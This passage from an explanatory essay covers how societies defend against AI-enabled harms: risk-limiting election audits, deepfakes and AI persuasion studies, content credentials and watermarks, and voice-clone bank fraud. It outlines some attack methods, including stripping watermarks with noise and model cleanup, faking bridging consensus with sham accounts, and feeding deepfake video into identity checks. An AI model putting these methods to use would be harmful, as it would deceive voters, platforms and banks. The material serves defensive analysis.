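Critics of waiting can argue that it lets lock-in grow. Pathways usually begin with small improvements and leave changes to the system itself until late in the century. Bloemen and colleagues accept that each improvement sinks more money into the old system, which makes a switch harder to justify. They found wide agreement that a switch to transformational measures will eventually be needed, but little thought about how to make it. They say nobody has yet dealt with the problem adequately.

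In the worked example, waiting with a timely signal remains cheaper unless the later rebuild costs about four times as much. Lock-in could plausibly raise the cost of moving a district by that much, since every new building adds to it. The example also holds the loss at 400, but in a growing city it would rise.

What people build in the meantime depends on what they expect the government to do. Bloemen and colleagues give the example of Dutch farmers, who are likely to hesitate to expand a business that needs plenty of fresh water until the government promises to supply it. In that case, leaving the decision open limits lock-in. But the Agency wanted its 2012 plan to reassure planners and investors that London would stay protected, which encourages them to keep building. Near the barrier, it now objects to homes on ground floors, and Greenwich Council's draft plan proposes taller buildings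 along the riverside. Fewer people there would be flooded in their homes, but more may end up living on the floodplain.

Defenders of pathways reply that cheap early steps can keep the later option open. In the example, each percentage point added to the chance of a timely rebuild is worth about 0.67, so spending 5 on preparations is worthwhile if they raise the chance by at least 8 points. The Agency has marked out areas of interest for a new barrier at Long Reach and Gravesend Reach, and intends to secure land rights for every option until it chooses one. It also wants new walls to have foundations strong enough to support higher walls later, and set itself a 2025 deadline for clarifying what the law requires of the walls' owners. The Dutch plan for the Rotterdam area likewise reserves land for widening rivers and pays for research into sending more of the Rhine's water down different branches.

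These steps cost little compared with a barrier, but they require a government to keep developers off valuable land for decades. They can also come too late. The Agency aims to have the land for a new barrier by 2050, but if London needs that barrier by 2060, construction may have to start by 2040, a decade before the Agency's target for securing the land.

The early steps on the Thames also keep only engineering options open, and nobody is reserving land where Londoners could move. That is defensible for this century, since the planners expected adaptation to reach its limits only if the sea rose by more than 5 metres. But if it ever rises that far, the city will have far more to move than it has today.

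## Election security

An election has to do at least three things: count votes correctly, admit only eligible voters, and give those voters a fair chance to form a judgement before they vote. AI threatens each of these in a different way, and the measures that protect the count do little to protect voters' judgement.

### Counting votes and checking who may vote

Scanners count most American ballots, so an attacker who altered their software could change a result. AI that finds software flaws makes such an attack easier. The main defence is a paper record. Voters mark a ballot by hand or check one that a machine has printed, and officials keep the paper after scanning it. Malicious code can change a scanner's reported total, but it can't alter the paper ballots in locked storage.

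Officials can then check the count without trusting the scanner, by drawing ballots at random and reading them. In a *risk-limiting audit*, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, they keep drawing until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result.

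A simple version for two candidates starts with a score of 1. If the reported winner's share is *p*, the auditors multiply the score by 2*p* for each ballot they draw for the winner and by 2(1 − *p*) for each ballot for the loser. With a risk limit of 5%, they stop when the score reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. For a reported result of 55% to 45%, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9. If the race was really a tie, the score does not grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance is even smaller if the reported loser won.

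| Reported result | Ballots to read on average, if the report is right |
|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | about 150 |
| 55% to 45% | about 600 |
| 51% to 49% | about 15,000 |
| 50.1% to 49.9% | about 1.5 million |

These sample sizes barely depend on the number of voters, so 600 ballots can confirm a ten-point win in a city or in a large state. A full hand count is simpler for very close races. Georgia counted about 5 million presidential ballots by hand in 2020 and confirmed the result. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017. Its officials roll dice in public to start the random selection, so that nobody can predict the sample.

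The American return to paper ballots was closer to restructuring than to defence, although people usually describe it as a defence. Many counties bought paperless touchscreen machines after the disputed election of 2000 and later replaced them with paper systems. The count then no longer depended on trusting the software, so better hacking tools hardly threaten it.

An audit of paper ballots fails if somebody swaps or loses them, and many voters don't check a ballot that a machine has printed for them. Seals, logs and observers from rival parties guard against tampering, and hand-marked ballots avoid the problem of unchecked printouts. An attacker would need helpers in many separate buildings to beat these precautions across a state, and AI does little to supply such helpers.

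Voter rolls are more exposed because officials keep them on networked computers. In 2016, Russian hackers broke into the Illinois voter database and copied records from it. Election offices now restrict access, log changes and keep offline copies, which are ordinary hardening measures. But the most useful protection is the provisional ballot, which works even after a break-in. In most states, voters whose names are missing from the rolls can cast one, and officials count it once they have confirmed from other records that the voter was eligible. An attacker who deletes names therefore causes delays more than lost votes, although long queues in targeted districts could still keep some people from voting.

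Checks on postal votes rely partly on signatures being hard to imitate, and AI makes imitating them easier. But a forger also needs the voter's ballot paper. AI doesn't make it much easier to steal ballots one at a time, and a voter may notice that their ballot never came.

### Deepfakes and the rules against them

Voters can't judge candidates well if they don't know what the candidates have said and done. A *deepfake* is a recording in which AI makes somebody appear to say or do something they didn't. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

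The usual defences are laws, platform rules and content removal. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that 28 US states have legislated on AI in political ads, mostly to require disclosure. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) notes that no federal rules cover AI's use in politics. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election. Groups there released AI attack ads months earlier, and PolitiFact reported that one organisation's ads had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by late June 2026.

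Stricter laws have conflicted with the constitutional protection of speech. California banned deceptive AI media about elections in 2024, and the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in 2025 under the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that made large platforms remove or label such material, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Narrower laws against lying about when or how to vote are probably easier to defend in court, but they would not cover most misleading ads.

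Google and Meta require advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content in political ads. This rule and the labels that platforms attach to ordinary posts both rely largely on the honesty of whoever posts the content. Platforms remove material after people have seen it, and anyone who has saved a copy can post it again.

The 2026 midterms were a serious test of these rules. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project identified at least $19.7 million in spending on AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads, about 1% of all ad spending in congressional and governors' races up to then (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By September, the project had counted 164 such ads and almost $80 million in spending (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Its October count was 220 videos and $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024 (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have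 poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). The post-election total was $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Poynter figures cited by Deck (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

More than 70% of the 220 videos had no disclosure. The true share is probably higher, because the Wesleyan researchers found some ads by searching for disclaimers, and AI is harder to recognise in an ad without one. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026), who help run the project, blame the patchwork of state laws.

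Some of these ads use AI in place of stock footage, for instance to show a handshake, and deceive no one. Others show opponents saying things they never said. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. Travis Ridout told Rogelberg that such an ad may influence even voters who recognise it as AI. If he is right, labelling the ad as AI-generated would remove only part of the harm.

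### Whether deepfakes have changed votes

Nobody seems to have measured how many votes the AI ads of 2026 moved. Research on ordinary political advertising suggests the number is small. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political ads on vote choice at less than one percentage point. AI makes ads cheaper to produce, but a voter still sees a short clip among many others. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* also describes growing evidence that AI ads can backfire.

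The argument that people overstated the danger of deepfakes relies mostly on evidence from 2024, when around half the world's population lived in countries holding elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 political deepfakes and found that half had no deceptive intent. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Edited clips and old pictures with false captions were already common, as The Texas Tribune (2026) notes, and they worked on viewers who wanted to believe them.

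This is a good argument against expecting one fake video to decide a national election. It is weaker as a forecast, since spending on AI ads grew more than 3,000-fold over the next two years. It also leaves out a harm that worries Ridout and that a count of fakes can't measure: voters may stop believing genuine recordings.

Overreaction can also do harm. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. The country voted again in May 2025, with that candidate barred. The court could not determine how people would have voted without the campaign, so it had to discard millions of valid ballots without knowing how many the campaign had influenced.

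### What conversations with AI do to opinions

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can answer each voter's objections. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published large experiments on how much this matters.

For the *Nature* paper, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for Harris or Donald Trump. They instructed the chatbots to be respectful and factual. According to Vargiu and Nai, three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, which measures preference rather than vote share. The effect was larger among the candidate's opponents. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

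Lin and colleagues found similar effects around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The shift reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims.

The *Science* study was much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. A typical conversation moved opinion 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The estimated effect for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was 15.9 points, or 26.5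 among people who disagreed at the start. In a follow-up with one model, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample, so their result on conversation deserves more weight. The two studies nearly agree on tailoring, since telling the model about the person added less than one point in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

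Information increased the models' persuasiveness most. When the researchers told models to argue with facts and evidence, the effect rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Accuracy fell at the same time. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to fabricate information made more of them and was no more persuasive. A perfect fact-checker could therefore remove the false claims and leave most of the effect.

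A government also could not easily keep persuasive AI away from campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model, trained a second model to predict which of its replies would persuade, and always sent the best candidate. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching a version of GPT-4o from the year before.

*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary on both papers, calls AI a "very good, but likely not superhuman" persuader on the average issue. People's attitudes to well-known candidates moved less than their attitudes to policies they had thought little about.

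Studies that measure only changed opinions may also miss much of what a campaign could gain from AI. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation with AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. The nearest equivalent in an election is getting supporters to turn out, though voting takes far more effort than signing a petition.

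### Getting voters to have the conversation

All these participants were paid to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the largest test in ordinary use, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters in three states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others had the plain version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

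The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The hidden persuasion had less effect mainly because it had little opportunity to work. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had seen the policy mentioned, and 40% never saw it mentioned even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page.

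The result is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, but it covers only one policy. The margin of error on the yes-or-no question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. If a company steered all its users the same way, a shift near the top of that range would decide many close elections.

Campaigns that argue openly also struggle to get people to listen. Suppose 5% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot, the conversation wins over 10% of them, and 40% of that effect lasts until polling day. The campaign gains 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.2% of the vote. If half of all voters had the conversation, it would gain 2%. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48–74 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. It concludes that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat,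 but that the risk would grow as more people used them.

### Why a defence can't block lawful persuasion

Election security measures are meant to detect things like altered code, forged ballots and fake recordings. When an adult chooses to discuss a candidate with a chatbot and it gives accurate arguments, there is nothing of this kind for a filter to remove. Campaigns are supposed to persuade voters, and it would be hard for a democracy to define "too persuasive" without giving the government power over political argument.

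A disclosure rule would be lighter and would let voters end the conversation, but it wouldn't stop the effect on those who stay, since participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Telling people which side a chatbot is on may do more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that chatbots seen as biased were less persuasive in conversations about economic misconceptions.

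When only people could persuade voters, campaigns faced practical limits that no law had to impose. To talk to a million voters one at a time, a party needed thousands of volunteers, and therefore thousands of supporters. Other people could also hear much of what a campaign told the public, and reply. A campaign with a good chatbot can hold these conversations without volunteers, and its rivals never see them. Equally good chatbots on both sides may cancel out much of each other's effect, but only if voters hear both.

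### Other ways for citizens to form a judgement

Restructuring would mean giving people a place to form judgements where they encounter opposing views, regardless of which side has the best persuader. Taiwan has tried this approach the longest. After protesters occupied its parliament in 2014 over a trade deal with China, volunteers from the civic technology group g0v built vTaiwan, a public consultation process that uses a program called Pol.is.

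On Pol.is, people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to each other. The software groups participants who vote alike, then identifies "bridging" statements that have support in every group. One way to score a statement is to multiply the shares that agree in each group. Suppose one group has 80 members and another has 20. Statement A has the support of 95% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, so 78 people agree with it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. Statement B has the support of 70% of each group, so 70 people agree with it and its score is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. A ranks first by total votes, but B ranks first by bridging score.

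The software therefore gives little reward for winning over only one camp. In 2015, a vTaiwan consultation on Uber found agreement on matters such as insurance and drivers' licences, which the government used in its new rules. By 2018, vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, about 80% of which had led to some government action. But roughly 200,000 people had taken part, less than 1% of the population, and the government had no duty to follow what they agreed on. The consultations dealt with regulation, and none replaced an election.

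Community Notes, which the social network X began testing in 2021, applies the same idea to misleading posts. Volunteers write a correction and others rate it. The software predicts each rating roughly as

*rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

X's Community Notes algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the algorithm attributes the high ratings to viewpoint and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X shows a note only if that score is high enough. According to a Noema essay by supporters of such tools, people across the political spectrum trust the notes, which roughly halve the resharing of the posts they correct. However, most proposed notes never reach the threshold, and those that do often appear after a post has done most of its spreading. The notes also correct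 only public posts, so they can't reach a private conversation with a chatbot.

Both systems are vulnerable to AI-run accounts, and bridging can let an attack succeed with few of them. In the example above, an attacker could add 30 accounts that vote like the smaller group on everything else but support statement A. Agreement in that group would rise from 2 out of 20 to 32 out of 50, or 64%, and A's score would rise to 0.61, ahead of B. This would fake a consensus without any change in the larger group. Such systems need some check that each account belongs to a different person, so they can't replace account hardening.

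Citizens' assemblies avoid this because their members meet in person. Organisers choose perhaps 100 people by lot, matched to the population by age, sex and region. Over several weekends, the members hear experts and advocates from each side, then vote on recommendations. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended ending the near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Members can still consult a chatbot at home, but they have to defend their conclusions to people who have heard the same evidence.

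Ireland's assembly mattered because a binding vote followed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention unfiltered, then weakened or dropped many of them. In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes that grew out of a later assembly, although the government had altered the wording. Even if 100 people deliberate well, everyone else still decides in the ordinary information environment. Most people invited to join an assembly decline, so members tend to be more interested in politics than the general public.

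AI might let more people deliberate. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2024 on a model that reads a small group's opinions, drafts a statement they might all accept and revises it after they criticise it. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The model did not check facts, and no decision depended on the outcome. If a government used one such model for thousands of groups, a slight slant in its drafts would reach all of them, so the organisers would need to let rival parties test it or supply competing drafts.

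## Content provenance

Citizens who deliberate together still have to agree on what happened, and much of what they know about distant events comes from photographs and recordings. Newspapers, insurers and courts rely on recordings too, and AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce. The usual response is to track *provenance*, meaning where a piece of media came from and what people have done to it since. This is mostly hardening, because its aim is to let everyone keep treating recordings as evidence. Some methods attach something to genuine recordings that fakes lack, and others mark the fakes.

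### How signed credentials work

The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Google, Meta and OpenAI sit on its steering committee, and The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok took a seat in July. The group calls its signed records Content Credentials. For a news photographer who takes a picture of a flood, they work like this:

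1. The camera records the image along with statements about it, such as the time and the camera model.
2. It computes a *hash* of the image, a short string of characters that would come out completely different if anyone altered a single pixel.
3. It puts the hashes of the image and the statements into a claim, then signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the private key can produce it. The statements, claim and signature together form a *manifest*, which travels inside the image file.
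4. When the photographer crops the picture, the editing program writes a new manifest. This lists the crop, contains a hash of the cropped image and refers back to the camera's manifest.
5. A reader's app recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks up whether a trusted authority issued the signer's certificate.

If a file matches its signed record, the reader knows whose key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that the reader does not learn whether the signed statements are true. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification therefore bases trust on the signer's identity.

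Signers can fail, as Nikon's Z6III did when a photographer used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get it to sign an image it had not captured. Nikon revoked its certificates for the Z6III in September 2025. The problem may extend beyond one camera, since Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the C2PA specifications do not meet their own security goals.

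Apple (2026) similarly criticizes C2PA because its record begins after capture and viewers can't detect a failure in the chain of edits. On the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple offers an optional mode in which the sensor itself signs the raw pixels. The phone adds two timestamps from Apple's servers, one from before the picture is taken and one from after. If the owner later wants a version to show people, Apple's servers check the signatures, process the raw data as little as possible and sign the result. Every such picture has the same Apple signature, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer.

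In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that has argued for such features for over a decade, regards Apple's feature as the most reliable method of capture so far. But he points out that Apple's technical paper doesn't mention whether the fraud checks catch a real photograph of a fake image on a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection.

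### Watermarks and detectors

People can remove a credential accidentally. The publication Indicator found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it to another platform stripped the information many services rely on to label it. A *watermark* lasts better because it is part of the picture. AI companies add it with software such as Google's SynthID, which changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching decoder can read.

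A watermark might consist of 100 hidden bits. In an unmarked photograph, the decoder will match about 50 of them by chance, and the odds of matching 80 or more are below one in a billion. In a marked picture, it might still match 90 after compression and cropping. With a threshold of 80, the decoder will recognise the damaged picture and almost never flag an unmarked one.

A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool made or altered a picture, but the absence of one shows little, because other tools may not add watermarks and anyone who runs an open model at home can delete the step that adds them. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers can also remove many invisible watermarks by adding noise to a picture and having another AI model clean it up. Forgers can also discredit a genuine photograph by copying a watermark onto it.

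Credentials and watermarks can support each other. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) describes using a watermark to recover a file's lost credentials. But unless software checks one against the other, a file can have both a valid credential that describes it as human work and a watermark from an AI generator.

Detectors are AI models trained to recognise traces of synthesis, such as lips that don't quite match the sound, so they need no cooperation from whoever made the file. In 2025, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested them on fakes that had circulated online the year before. On a standard measure of how well detectors separate fake from real, the leading open-source ones scored 45–50% lower than they had on older laboratory benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of the roughly 90% accuracy the researchers estimated for human forensic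 analysts.

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 videos sent to a newsroom are fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos will flag 9 fakes and about 50 genuine videos. About 85% of its alarms will be false.

### What a missing credential shows

Most pictures online have no credential, so viewers need to know what a missing credential means. YouTube can show a "captured with a camera" notice on videos with suitable credentials, but Google's *Building trust on YouTube* warns that a missing notice doesn't mean somebody altered the video.

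How much a missing credential shows depends on how many honest videos have one. Suppose that 10% of the videos of an event are fake, that forgers can't get credentials, and that a share *c* of the genuine videos reach viewers with theirs intact. Then

*chance that a video without a credential is fake = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − c))*

| Genuine videos that arrive with a credential | Chance that a video without one is fake |
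|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

A missing credential proves almost nothing until nearly all honest content has one. Even at 90% coverage, nearly half of the videos without a credential are genuine, and many of these will come from people who have old phones or good reasons to hide their identity.

The value of *c* depends on how many videos still carry a credential when viewers see them. If 90% of cameras signed their videos but platforms kept the signature on only a third of those videos, *c* would be 30%, and a video without a credential would have a 14% chance of being fake.

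### What platforms do with credentials

Platforms have been losing most of these signals. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a credential to eight large platforms. According to its article in the AI Incident Database, all eight stripped the credential, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

Indicator ran a larger test of labels, also in late 2025. It published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.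 Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

These were easy cases, because the files came from well-known companies that had promised to mark their output. Many of the failures occurred because companies hadn't coordinated. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta's tool recorded an image's AI origin in a part of the file that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't check, while Pinterest read OpenAI's credentials but not Google's. Companies could fix this without new technology, so the figures are better evidence of weak incentives than of a flaw in signing.

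### Labelling laws

Governments have begun to require what companies had promised voluntarily. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in machine-readable form. Organisations that use it must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says these duties began on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. The code is voluntary and offers companies a recognised way to comply. By mid-November, the Commission listed 266 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and Midjourney were not on the list, but the law still applies to them.

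California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026, and the state rewrote it within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new version, in force since 30 September. The law now covers every public generative AI system in the state, instead of only those with more than a million users. Providers must still embed a hidden disclosure that is extremely hard to remove in images, video and audio, but they no longer have to offer users a visible label.

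According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 amendment prohibits large platforms from knowingly removing provenance data that follows a recognised standard, as far as this is technically feasible. The ban starts in January 2027, and camera makers have duties from 2028. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. If California enforces the amendment, the next audits should produce very different results.

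China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025. Platforms must also look for unmarked AI content and label it as suspected, so they have to rely on detectors. Enforcement became stricter in 2026, largely because of the labelling rules, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that one campaign removed 5.6 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts. But the campaign also targeted impersonation, vulgar content and harm to minors, so these numbers don't measure how many AI videos are labelled.

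All three sets of rules work mainly through companies. A fraudster who runs an open model at home has little reason to obey them.

### How labels change what readers believe

If platforms label only some fakes, readers may take the rest for genuine. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this with warnings on false news headlines. Without any warnings, participants were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When some had warnings, the figure fell to 16.1% for the headlines with warnings but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without them. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, presumably because readers could then see that a headline without a mark had not been checked.

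Another experiment published that year, by Katherine Clayton and colleagues, found that warning tags had no such effect on headlines without tags. The danger is plausible, but its size probably depends on how people interpret a missing label. Both experiments used fact-checkers' verdicts on text, so they are only indirect evidence about AI labels on video.

Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading news made people believe true headlines less. In 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found the same problem with warnings about deepfakes. The warnings made people more likely to call genuine political videos fake, and didn't help them recognise manipulated ones.

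Labels can also directly reduce trust in honest content. When Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi labelled headlines as AI-generated in a 2024 study, readers trusted the headlines less, even when they were true or written by people. K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues showed credentials to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The credentials helped them doubt deceptive images, but incomplete or invalid credentials led some to disbelieve honest images. Ordinary editing and uploading often break credentials, so this mistake could be common.

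### How courts decide whether to trust a recording

The alternative is to stop treating a recording as evidence in itself. Noema suggests going back to an older view in which we believe a photograph, like a painting, only if we trust the people who vouch for it. Courts already work largely this way.

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that wants to use a recording must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party says it is. A witness often testifies under oath that a photograph accurately shows what they saw. The other side can question the witness, who risks prosecution for lying. If a security camera filmed an event nobody saw, someone can instead testify that the system worked reliably. Since 2017, a qualified person has also been able to certify in writing that a digital copy matches the original, usually by comparing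 hashes.

The weak point is the low standard for admitting evidence. For example, anyone who knows a person's voice can authenticate a recording of it, and a good clone may fool them. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a 2025 California housing case, the plaintiffs submitted a deepfake of a witness. The judge dismissed the case after noticing the flat voice and repeated expressions, which a better fake might not have had.

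The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has considered two changes:

- A draft Rule 901(c) deals with suspected deepfakes. A party that calls a recording fake would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not genuine. The first step stops lawyers from delaying trials by crying "deepfake" at every recording. In 2025, the committee decided to hold this draft in reserve, since few deepfakes had reached the courts.
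- A proposed Rule 707 deals with evidence that everyone knows a machine produced, such as a program's analysis of an accident. If no expert testifies about it, it would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the normal timetable, it can't take effect before December 2027.

Only the first would help against fakes presented as genuine recordings. Louisiana has gone further by requiring lawyers, since August 2025, to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it. This rule doesn't depend on a detector, because it makes a named lawyer answerable for the evidence.

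Relying on people to vouch for a video has drawbacks. A person who filmed a beating alone may have no other witness, and jurors may distrust them for bad reasons. Courts can also take months over a question that a newsroom has to settle in an hour, and most people who post videos online are not under oath or cross-examined.

Society would also lose a defense against politicians' false denials if it stopped believing recordings. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians gained support by falsely dismissing written reports of a scandal as misinformation. This generally didn't work when people had seen a video. The researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so video may protect the public less now.

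### Signatures for people who vouch

Defenders of provenance reply, with good reason, that vouching itself needs signatures. Anyone can copy a newspaper's logo or clone its presenter, so readers need a way to check that the newspaper published a video. C2PA can provide this.

It also greatly reduces the problem of missing credentials. A single organisation can sign everything it publishes without waiting for every camera and platform to support credentials. Once people know that a ministry signs all its videos, an unsigned video on its own website or app is a clear warning. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes a British trial, announced in October 2026, that puts credentials on some government content. On social media, a missing signature will be a reliable warning only if platforms stop stripping credentials.

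In C2PA's original design, the signature comes from the company that made the camera or software. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension, lets a person or organisation add their own signature to the same file and state what part they played. The company's signature helps a viewer judge whether a device captured the image, which supports the old habit of trusting recordings, while the added signature gives the viewer somebody to hold responsible.

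Naming people can put them in danger, though. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker gives her name and email address when she installs C2PA software. She later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but her credentials could reveal her identity. A newspaper could check the footage, remove her details and sign the published version itself. Readers would then depend on the newspaper's checks, as they do when it quotes an unnamed official.

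## Banks and payments

A bank often has seconds to decide whether to send a customer's money, and instant payments are hard to recall. AI helps criminals pose as customers or as people customers trust, and it helps them break into banks' computers. It may also lead many banks and investors to make the same move at the same time.

### Cloned voices and faces

A bank's voice check turns a caller's speech into a list of numbers describing how the person sounds, then compares it with a list made from an earlier recording. Cloning software makes a similar description from a voice sample, often less than a minute long, and generates new speech to match it, so a good clone produces numbers close to those the bank has on file.

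Video checks have the same weakness. Many banks open accounts for people who photograph an identity document and then film their own face, turning their head on request to show that they aren't holding up a photo. Software can now put another person's face on a fraudster as he moves, and send the altered video to the bank's app in place of the camera's live video.

A clone can also fool the person making the payment, rather than the bank. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. The criminals did not have to get past any of the bank's checks, because the employee was entitled to make the payments. British banks call this *authorised push payment (APP) fraud*, as opposed to unauthorised fraud, in which criminals move the money themselves.

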